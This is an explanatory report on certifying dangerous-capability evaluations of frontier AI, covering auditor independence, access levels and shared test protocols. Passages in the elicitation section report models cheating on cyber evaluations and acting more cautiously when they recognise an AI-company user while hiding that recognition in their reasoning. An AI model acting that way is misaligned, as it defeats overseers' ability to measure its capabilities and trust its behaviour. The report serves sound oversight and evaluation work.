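# Certifying AI dangerous-capability evaluations: independent auditors, shared protocols and disagreement

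## What certifying a dangerous-capability evaluation involves

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system has an ability that could enable severe harm, such as carrying out a network attack or helping to make a biological weapon. Developers run these evaluations on their most advanced models, called frontier models, and since 2023 outside bodies have run them too, often in the last weeks before a release. With certification, an independent body would also state that a claim about the model meets a specified standard. A government, customer or insurer could then rely on the claim without repeating the work.

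The tests matter because developers have written them into their own rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that itself tests AI models, lists twelve companies with a published frontier safety policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Every policy studied in the survey's first version, from August 2024, used thresholds. A threshold is a stated level of dangerous capability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Typical thresholds concern help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and systems that can copy themselves or automate AI research.

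### One cyber test and one biology test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) relies heavily on capture-the-flag challenges, a type of cyber test described in its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024). Testers hide a string of text, the flag, in a target computer system. They connect the model to a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory, retries and instructions, and tell it to find the flag. A program can score the attempt by checking whether the model returns the right text. Longer versions simulate a whole attack on a network, and the model has to get through many steps in sequence. In spring 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks.

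Evaluators can't test biological capabilities as directly. Nobody can responsibly ask a model to help build a weapon and then check whether it works, so evaluators use proxies and have to justify them. The easiest proxy to run is a set of questions. On AISI's sets, people with a doctorate or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, and frontier models have since far exceeded the biology figure. These questions test knowledge, but laboratory work also requires planning procedures and working out why they failed, and AISI tests models on both of those skills. The closest evidence comes from human uplift studies, in which researchers compare people who use the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. These studies take a long time and need careful design, and AISI does not think it practical to run one for every capability of concern.

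### From a score to a decision

Four separate statements come between the test and any action, and each requires something the previous one does not supply. The example in the table is invented.

| Statement | Cyber example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The model completed the simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. | The harness worked, the scoring was right and the model did not cheat. |
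| Capability claim | The model can attack a small, weakly defended network without human help. | The simulation resembles real networks, and the testers drew out the model's best performance. |
| Threshold finding | The model has reached the developer's level for stronger cyber safeguards. | The threshold's wording is precise, and someone fixed beforehand which results count. |
| Decision | The developer releases the model with filters that block requests for attacks. | The filters are adequate for that level of capability. |

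Deciding whether a measured capability crosses a threshold is probably the least developed step. AISI wants to tie each threshold to a set of evaluations and define in advance which results lie above it, but in 2024 it described this as a long-term ambition. Developers' own procedures tend to start by trying to rule capabilities out. In one framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), if preliminary tests cannot rule out a hazardous capability, the developer runs deeper tests to find out whether the model has reached the threshold.

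Evaluation findings sometimes lead to action. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), recent models crossed developers' thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the developers responded with stronger security and deployment protections. There is less public evidence that companies respond to outside evaluators. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues reviewed 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate response on the public record. They counted a response only if the company had documented it and linked it to the finding, so the figure reflects what outsiders can verify more than what companies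 did, and an undisclosed fix counts as no response.

### What an auditor can sign

People often use several words for this work interchangeably. An evaluation is a single test or measurement of a system, such as a capture-the-flag run. An assessment is a judgement on a claim, based on evaluations, documents and interviews. In an audit, an independent body checks a developer's claims against a standard and signs a finding. Certification is the signed statement, on which others may rely, that a claim meets the standard. Accreditation is an authority's formal recognition that an auditor or laboratory is competent to do a given kind of work.

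The literature uses "evaluation" and "assessment" in different ways. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by researchers from more than twenty organisations, applies "evaluation" to the analysis of companies as well as models. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, uses "assessment" for procedures that test a model for dangerous capabilities. A client who receives an "assessment" should find out what work was done.

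An auditor could sign any of the first three statements in the table. To sign the score, the auditor confirms that this version of the model, in this harness, produced this result on this date, which is close to the everyday work of a testing laboratory. To sign the capability claim, the auditor has to judge whether the tasks were realistic and whether the testers tried hard enough. To sign the threshold finding, the auditor also needs a threshold that two careful readers would apply the same way. The decision stays with the developer, or with a regulator with the power to make it. An auditor can at most confirm that the developer followed its own published policy.

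With each of these signatures, the auditor vouches for one claim about one version of the model, based on the evidence and access available at the time, and does not vouch that the model is safe. A model that falls short of a biology threshold may still be dangerous in ways nobody tested, and a new tool or further training may carry it over the threshold a month later. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds. They also describe the "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public takes a clean audit as a guarantee that there is no fraud, while auditors work to a narrower mandate. Readers could easily make the same mistake about a certificate with the words "dangerous capability" on it.

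### Why a missing ability is hard to certify

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) argues for giving AI institutions similar to TÜV, the German system of independent inspection, before its first disaster. The first TÜV grew out of an association that more than twenty entrepreneurs founded to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865. This is a reasonable model for institutions but a misleading one for measurement. A laboratory measures the strength of a steel by pulling a specimen until it breaks and recording the load. The specimen cannot underperform, whereas a model may fail a task simply because the testers wrote a poor prompt, supplied the wrong tools or stopped too soon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes the metrology of AI safety, the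 science of measuring it, as still "relatively immature".

A genuine success proves that the ability exists, at least in the test setting, whereas a failure proves only that one set-up did not bring it out. Even for that set-up, a model that fails a simulated attack in all of 20 independent attempts could still have a true success rate as high as about 14% at 95% confidence, because (1 − 0.14)²⁰ ≈ 0.05. An attacker with ten tries at that rate would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Further failed attempts lower this upper bound, but only for the same harness, budget and prompts.

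Most of the difficulty lies in elicitation, which means getting the best performance a system can give. Testers rewrite prompts, adjust settings, train the model further on similar tasks, break its safeguards and build better software around it. In 2024 AISI wrote that it was still a long way from being able to claim that it could elicit as much as a well-motivated actor could. Computing budgets have since become a larger part of the problem, and a negative finding means almost nothing unless the budget is reported with it. Evaluators cap the steps, time or money a model may use, which keeps tests affordable and comparable. Until recently the caps made little difference, because models lost track of long tasks and stopped improving early. Work by AISI with the commercial evaluator Irregular suggests that standard set-ups may now underestimate the most that models can do on cyber tasks. AISI's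 *More compute, more capability* (2026) extends this finding to agents generally. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can do*, success rates across seven benchmarks rose by up to 25 percent with more computing time, and newer models gained most.

Some test runs count as failures even though the model never attempted the task. For AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, staff reviewed the records of 6,390 test runs and found refusals and faulty tools among them. A model that refuses to attack a server scores zero, the same as a model that does not know how. Models may also answer differently depending on who they think the user is. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) describes an experiment in which the non-profit Transluce kept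 the tasks the same and changed the user identity presented to the model. Answers tended to be more cautious when the user was presented as an employee of an AI company. The effects were small on average, but the newer models no longer revealed in their visible reasoning that they had recognised the person.

Successes can also mislead. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and testers inflate scores if they tune a harness on the tasks they later score. These errors are easier to catch than underestimates of capability, because an auditor can read the transcript of a success to see how the model got there, while no transcript shows what the model would have done with a better prompt.

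A negative finding therefore has to rest on an argument. In November 2024 AISI published a template for an "inability" argument, which argues that a model lacks offensive cyber capabilities. The template is meant to be part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. An auditor who signed such a finding would be vouching that the tests covered the plausible routes to harm, that the testers worked about as hard as a real attacker would, and that the model still fell short by some margin. AISI recommends partial credit for incomplete solutions, which shows how far the model fell short.

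Outside evaluators often cannot put in that effort. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that these evaluators often get limited access, information and time. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biology capabilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra before its release, one fewer than OpenAI had agreed to, so it narrowed its assessment. AISI's plan allows one to two weeks for a standard round of tests and several weeks for a deep one.

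### Who does the testing

Andrew Freedman, head of the non-profit Fathom, gave NPR an estimate of a few dozen organisations in the field worldwide. Governments run some of them. Britain set up AISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in February 2025; its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Such bodies can draw on national-security information that private testers lack. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that AISI sees models before release under voluntary agreements, and that in October 2026 it was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon among others. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to demand the models.

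METR, SecureBio and Transluce are non-profits. Apollo Research is often grouped with them, though Cavanaugh and Camilleri class it with Britain's assurance firms. Irregular is a commercial company that specialises in cyber tests. In *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, Scale AI announced a partnership with the American institute, then called US AISI, to create tests that developers could take voluntarily. In September 2026 Anthropic brought in the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, with access much like an employee's.

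### Whether anyone issues certificates

On 24 October 2024, AISI said the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to work as certification, by which it meant confident assurance that a particular system is safe. It valued them as a snapshot of a system's capabilities, a check on companies' claims and a spur to better safety work. Assurance that a system is safe is the most ambitious kind of certification. AISI's objection does not obviously apply to a signed statement that a laboratory ran a named test correctly, or even that a model fell below one threshold under stated conditions, because such statements require much less mature science.

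Two years later nobody appears to issue certificates of either kind for frontier models' dangerous capabilities. AISI's list of posts up to 26 October 2026 includes neither a certification scheme nor a withdrawal of the 2024 view, and that month the institute was still setting out which technical practices developers most urgently need. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* (2026) notes that the institute does not approve or ban models. Krywko (September 2026) found no standard for a rigorous audit, and without one an auditor has nothing to certify against. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of California's frontier AI law, concludes that the state still needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. In autumn 2026, leading American developers made a voluntary pledge at the White House to work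 with an external auditor or evaluator.

Clients today receive a report. Evaluators publish some reports in full, and developers summarise others in the system cards released with new models, often with little detail on method. Several evaluators also disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest under AEF-1, a voluntary standard. Brundage and colleagues say that the strongest grades of audit they describe, in which the auditor could rule out deception by the company, are not yet feasible.

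There is also no accreditation scheme for auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose one, and in November 2026 Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggested that AISI help to set requirements for assurance firms and that the UK Accreditation Service "certify" the firms that meet them. This would be accreditation in the usual sense, because it would assess a firm's competence. Until such a scheme exists, whoever commissions an audit has to judge the auditor's competence on their own.

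## Choosing auditors who are competent, independent and well informed

Arranging a certification means deciding who selects the auditor, who pays, what the auditor must know, and what the auditor may see and for how long. At present the developer makes most of these choices. A poor choice on one can undermine the others. An auditor with no stake in the result can still reach the wrong conclusion if the company shows too little. Even with full access, an auditor may soften the report if the company can end the arrangement.

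### Who selects the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI choose the organizations that review them, and experts quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* worry that this could weaken the reviewers' independence. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who will work on its premises, and it may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company has good reasons to vet people who will have access to its systems, but it could also use this power to reject a reviewer it expects to be difficult, and outsiders would struggle to tell why the reviewer was rejected.

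According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic likens its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's access but not its selection, because a bank inspector answers to an authority that the bank did not choose and cannot dismiss, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

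There is good experimental evidence that this difference matters, though it comes from factories. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a new audit system in the Indian state of Gujarat. Polluting plants there had to commission a yearly environmental audit. They hired and paid the auditor themselves, much as AI developers choose their evaluators now. Working with the state regulator for two years, the economists randomly divided 473 plants into a group that kept the old system and a group of 233 that got a new one with these features:

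- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so the plant had no hold over their income.
- Independent technicians went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, when the true share was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. In response, plants cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from random assignment, pay or re-checks.

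Frontier AI auditing doesn't assign auditors at random or pay them from a central pool. Several evaluators take no fee from developers, though, which removes one of the pressures the Gujarat auditors faced. Nobody repeats a random sample of an evaluator's runs. Work is re-checked only when two bodies happen to test the same model, as Apollo Research and AISI did with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

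A client could copy some of this cheaply by drawing the auditor by lot from a shortlist of qualified bodies and paying a different body to repeat a random sample of the test runs. The shortlist would be small, because the field has only a few dozen organisations, and far fewer in biology. Repeat measurements would also be less decisive than in Gujarat, where a technician could put a probe in the same chimney. A second team could get a different score from the same model by using a better harness, even if the first team was honest.

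### Who pays

Koivula and Tlaie say that many assessors are small organisations that can easily come to depend on the companies they assess. The risk grows if one developer supplies most of an assessor's contracts. As a warning, they cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts and ignored signs of fraud. They also cite research on financial auditing in which similar incentives shifted auditors' findings in management's favour.

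The best-known AI evaluators have refused fees. METR is funded by donations and accepts no compensation for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It does accept model access and tokens, the units companies use to meter model use, and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Transluce also takes no payment for its OpenAI pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks.

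Even an evaluator that refuses a developer's fee depends on the developer for access to future models. This gives the developer leverage, because an evaluator that cannot test the next model before release has little to offer. Paying evaluators from a central pool would not fix this. Someone other than the developer would have to grant access, through a law or a contract that guarantees the evaluator can return regardless of what it found last time.

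Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed a shorter list, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories say that a frontier developer should not own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and that no payment or reward may depend on the findings. A client considering a large consulting firm should first check whether the firm has other business with the developer, since such firms may also build services on the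 developer's models.

### AEF-1 and the conflicts it misses

The forum, an industry group of evaluators, also publishes the voluntary AEF-1 standard. Its conditions include the following:

- The evaluator has enough technical access to assess the characteristics under evaluation.
- The developer exercised no organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- The evaluator disclosed potential conflicts of interest, including any equity stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator.
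- The evaluator states whether anyone working on the evaluation is also employed by the developer or a direct competitor.

Evaluators complete a checklist on these points and publish it with their findings. Readers can learn from it what conditions the evaluators worked under, but not whether the tests were good.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) is the fullest criticism of the standard. Its main complaint is that the employment question covers only the present. An evaluator who left the company last month, recently finished consulting for it or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman cites METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic, on which one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment.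 METR had disclosed this conflict to readers, which is how he found it, but the standard's question missed it. He also names a researcher who moved from OpenAI to METR and then worked on a report that covered OpenAI. That report's checklist omits the move.

AEF-1 also leaves a gap when a rival developer owns part of an auditor, because its clause on control covers only the company under evaluation. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, in April 2025, and Goodfire became an embedded assessor at OpenAI in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman has no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and the case shows a gap in the rules more than any misconduct. He contrasts these rules with American heart-disease guidelines, under which a panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer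 may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

A client can close most of these gaps with a longer questionnaire. It should ask about jobs, consulting and offers over the past four years, shares held by close relatives, the evaluator's main donors and their stakes in AI companies, and investments by rivals. The field is small and recruits from the developers, so a client who rejected everyone with a past tie might have nobody left. It is more realistic to keep people with past ties out of the final judgement, as the heart panels do.

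### What competence to require

The skills an auditor needs depend on the type of assessment. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which examine whether a developer's own tests support its conclusions, from robustness assessments, which apply independent methods. For a confirmatory assessment, the auditor must be able to spot flaws in the developer's argument, such as an unrealistic task or an overlooked refusal. For a robustness assessment, the auditor must also be able to build tasks and a harness and get the best performance out of the model. Someone who is good at reviewing other people's evaluations may not have this experience, and may never have run a large cyber test, for example.

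Auditors also need to know the subject. Those checking a biology claim should have done the laboratory work and be able to tell when a plausible protocol would fail in the lab, and those checking a cyber claim should have attacked real networks. Few organisations combine this knowledge with skill in testing models and reviewing a company's governance, so Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia. The qualifications auditors should have are still unsettled. The European Commission's AI Office held a workshop on them and published a report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

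Without accreditation to rely on, a client can test candidate auditors by giving each one a released model and a fixed budget, then seeing how close they get to the model's best published score on some task. An evaluator who reaches only half that score will probably underestimate an unreleased model too. The client can also check whether a candidate's past reports give budgets, failed runs and the reasons for negative findings. This is a suggestion, and no evaluator is known to have been hired this way.

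### What the auditor may see, and for how long

Two frameworks published in January 2026 help to describe access, and their similar labels are easy to confuse. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence a whole audit can support. The levels range from a time-limited audit of a system at the lowest to continuous verification at the highest, but none is defined by a fixed number of weeks.

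| Level | Access and duration | Confidence it supports | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit that relies heavily on what the company provides | Findings mainly about one system, if the company's information is right | The peak of practice in January 2026; recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on company statements | Findings about risks across the company as well | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
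| AAL-3 | Wider access to systems and internal processes, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Higher confidence, though short of ruling out deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification built to withstand deception | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An AAL-1 audit could support a finding that one model fell short of a cyber threshold. Anyone relying on that finding would be trusting the developer to have supplied the right model and honest information about it. An auditor needs at least AAL-2 to determine whether the company is using a stronger model internally.

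Charnock and colleagues grade the inputs to a dangerous-capability evaluation instead. They treat access to the model, information about it and time as separate quantities, then combine model access and information into three access levels:

- **AL1** gives black-box access, meaning that the evaluator can send queries and read the answers, with minimal information. It might suit a minor update.
- **AL2** adds grey-box access to some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and substantial information. It might suit a release with a marked jump in capability.
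- **AL3** gives white-box access, which includes all internal activity and the ability to train the model further, with comprehensive information. It might suit a step change in capability, or a case where the decision to release depends on the result.

The three levels are an attempt to specify what counts as "appropriate" access for external evaluators, which the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to give without further detail. Black-box access can include a version of the model trained not to refuse, with the safety filters off, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. With these, an evaluator can often tell whether the model is refusing a task or is unable to do it. Further training may bring out abilities that prompting alone can't.

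More access also creates risks for the developer. Word probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and architecture, and evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage most of these risks with measures common elsewhere, such as temporary accounts, on-site document rooms and one employee to handle requests. That seems right for documents and interviews but less certain for white-box testing, because some of the privacy-preserving tools that would make it safer are still too slow or cumbersome for large models.

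They found that access before release ranged from none to more than 20 working days. Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such a short period leaves no time to design new tests, and a team that discovers a broken tool on the third day may not be able to repeat its runs.

A public authority may eventually get more access than any private auditor can negotiate. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), draft EU rules from the spring would let evaluators for the European Commission use model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that a provider gives its own employees.

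### What Anthropic and OpenAI granted in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators deep access in September 2026. On 15 October Anthropic announced three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews, those in the middle tier get more information and better publication rights, and those in the top tier have access close to an employee's. At the time of the announcement, only METR had top-tier access, and Anthropic described its other partnerships, including the one with Accenture's AI business Faculty, as early-stage and more limited. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November.

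| Evaluator and host | Staff | Duration | Access | Exclusions | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (top tier) | 6 | Unconfirmed | Company laptops, office space and internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | No fee |
| SecureBio at Anthropic (lowest tier) | Unconfirmed | One review | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Material outside the review's scope | Unconfirmed |
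| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | Selected models and training checkpoints, code, training data, reasoning traces, approved staff | Material withheld for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons | Unconfirmed |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Model internals during training runs | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| METR at OpenAI | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Two assessments centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Unconfirmed | No fee |
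| Transluce at OpenAI | Unconfirmed | 6 weeks from early December | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, transcripts, safety-case documents | Anything beyond this unless OpenAI agrees | No fee; OpenAI covers computing |

OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because the data is unfavourable. The terms of their agreement come from Zvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes both parties, and from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

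These arrangements do not match the access levels exactly. Transluce will have generous access, with about 30 working days and a good deal of internal information, but reading a model's raw reasoning still counts as black-box access. METR's position at Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2, because the team can examine the company as well as its models. The term "employee-level" slightly overstates METR's access, since the team cannot examine the architecture.

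For a certificate on dangerous capabilities, the subject of the auditors' work matters more than its scale. OpenAI's four pilots concern alignment and safeguards, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend and whether the company would notice if they did not. None tests whether a model has reached a biological or cyber threshold. Apollo will investigate whether models could covertly work against the company, and Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, which makes it closer to technical help than to an audit.

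The pilots could still support a capability finding indirectly. If Apollo found that a model was hiding its behaviour from its developers, nobody should trust a low capability score from that model. OpenAI arranges its outside capability tests separately, and for GPT-5 these covered offensive cybersecurity and planning laboratory work. SecureBio's review bears most directly on weapons of those at Anthropic, but it is in the lowest tier. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards.

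Critics say OpenAI has not delivered the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees at all (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's team may speak to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance, but if anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, where they might learn of problems they had not thought to ask about. Anthropic's management, by contrast, has encouraged employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues.

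OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors may ask to speak to people not on the approved list and can obtain official statements about things they learn informally. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, said the assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

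The critics are right about the wording of the promise, and Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Whether that access is enough depends on the claim being checked. A team with the test, the transcripts and the model can do much of the work of checking whether an alignment test measures what it should. But it would badly need the conversations it cannot see if it were asked whether OpenAI has overlooked warning signs.

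### How unequal access changes a finding

Two equally skilled auditors can disagree because one had more time or better access to the model. Suppose a model completes a simulated network attack in 10% of attempts. Auditor A has four days and makes 10 attempts, while Auditor B has six weeks and makes 60. A has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35) of seeing no successes and honestly reporting that the model never succeeded. B's chance is about 0.2%. A would be even more likely to see no successes if it had only the public version of the model, with its refusals and filters.

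A real example is METR's work at Anthropic on how much AI is speeding up AI research, one of the capabilities that developers set thresholds for. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, while METR, using internal data between 12 August and 29 October, estimated 1.9. METR explained that its figure included models Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The two figures are statistically compatible, since the 95% confidence interval on METR's runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The extra models affected the interpretation more than the estimate. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting acceleration, but he thinks this argument fails once the unreleased models are included.

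Access also affects what kind of finding an auditor can make. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's argument did not adequately support its conclusion. One weak point was a staff survey, because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. For the same section of the August report, METR had a private version and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It also judged that the public report understated how much research was accelerating.

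Another METR team had much less information when it reviewed a different section of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. The three reviews cover different sections or dates, so they are not a controlled comparison. They do show that once METR had the data, it moved from criticising a company's reasoning to giving a view on whether a threshold had been crossed.

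A client who hires two auditors should negotiate the same model version, information and working time for both, and have each record what it requested and what the developer refused. If the developer will not grant equal terms, the auditor with less access can still check the other's reasoning, but its failure to find a capability should count for less.

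## Writing a test protocol that several auditors can share

Two auditors with the same model, information and time can still get different scores, because every test involves dozens of small choices about prompts, tools and scoring. A shared protocol is a written procedure, followed by several evaluators, that fixes the tasks, harness, budget, scoring and reporting before anyone runs the model. National AI institutes have tried parts of this in joint exercises, and standards bodies and OpenAI have published guidance, but whoever arranges a certification still has to supply most of the numbers in the protocol.

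### What happened when institutes ran the same tests

The institutes belong to a network whose members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network runs joint exercises to improve methods, and the results are not judgments of the models.

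The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) ran a pilot just before its founding meeting. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on school mathematics problems. All three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet their scores differed by more than five percentage points. The teams exchanged code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the model's final answer and how long an answer it allowed. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to Britain's 94.8% and America's 96.4%.

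On a second test, of reading comprehension, the scores differed because the teams put in different amounts of effort. The American team spent longer on its prompts and had the model reason before answering, and the model scored 82.7%. The Singaporean and British teams used basic instructions, and the model scored 77.5% and 73.3%. None of these scores was wrong, but a client who saw only one would get a different impression of the model depending on which one it was.

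The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes therefore agreed on prompts for the next exercise's cyber tests at the start, which saved time afterwards, according to the Network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). This time the disagreements were about grading. Automated grades looked similar across languages until native speakers read the answers and found discrepancies, especially in Telugu and Farsi. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human graders also occasionally changed their own judgements when they saw the same prompt again.

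*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes the third and largest exercise, which tested agents (models that use tools over many steps). In the cyber part, three institutes ran 119 tasks with the same baseline settings and then varied one setting at a time.

| Exercise | Who ran the tests | Models | Held constant | Where results diverged | What changed afterwards |
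|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, late 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Benchmarks and broad strategy | Reading of answers, length limits, effort on prompts | Members agreed on cyber prompts in advance |
| Languages and cyber, early 2025 | Singapore (languages), with repeats by Australia and Japan; UK (cyber) | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (languages); Mistral Large (cyber) | Prompts, grading guide | Human and automated grades | Two automated graders instead of one; human graders no longer saw the automated grades beside their own |
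| Agents, report of 2026 | UK, EU AI Office, Australia (cyber); Singapore (data leaks and fraud) | Two open models (cyber); one open and one closed (leaks and fraud) | For cyber: 10 attempts, 2.5 million tokens, same tools and temperature | Temperature, grading, faulty test environments | Singapore and South Korea ran a follow-up on data leaks |

US AISI and UK AISI also ran "separate but complementary tests" on two of the leading models of late 2024, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, before their release. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks, which is partly justified because the tests were separate. Separate tests cover more ground in the short time before release, but neither institute's score can serve as a repeat measurement of the other's.

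In June 2026, Singapore and Korea jointly evaluated whether agents expose sensitive data in ordinary use, a problem that had come up in the third exercise (Singapore AISI and Korea AISI, 2026). Joint testing is useful practice for certification, but the conditions are easier because the capability tests in the network's exercises all used open models, so no company's release date depended on the result.

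### The claim

A protocol should begin by stating the claim, because the choice of harness depends on it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of claim.

| Claim | Harness it needs | What the report should explain |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability:** the system can do this type of task when testers draw out its best performance | The strongest credible one, with the tools and budget a capable user would have | Why this set-up is a fair stand-in for the real capability |
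| **Comparison:** one system outperforms another | One shared harness, or a fixed set chosen beforehand | The common tasks, scoring and budget, and what each system cost to run |
| **Safeguard strength:** the protections withstand a given attacker | One built for the strongest credible attack by that attacker | The safeguards in place, the attack strategy and the effort allowed |

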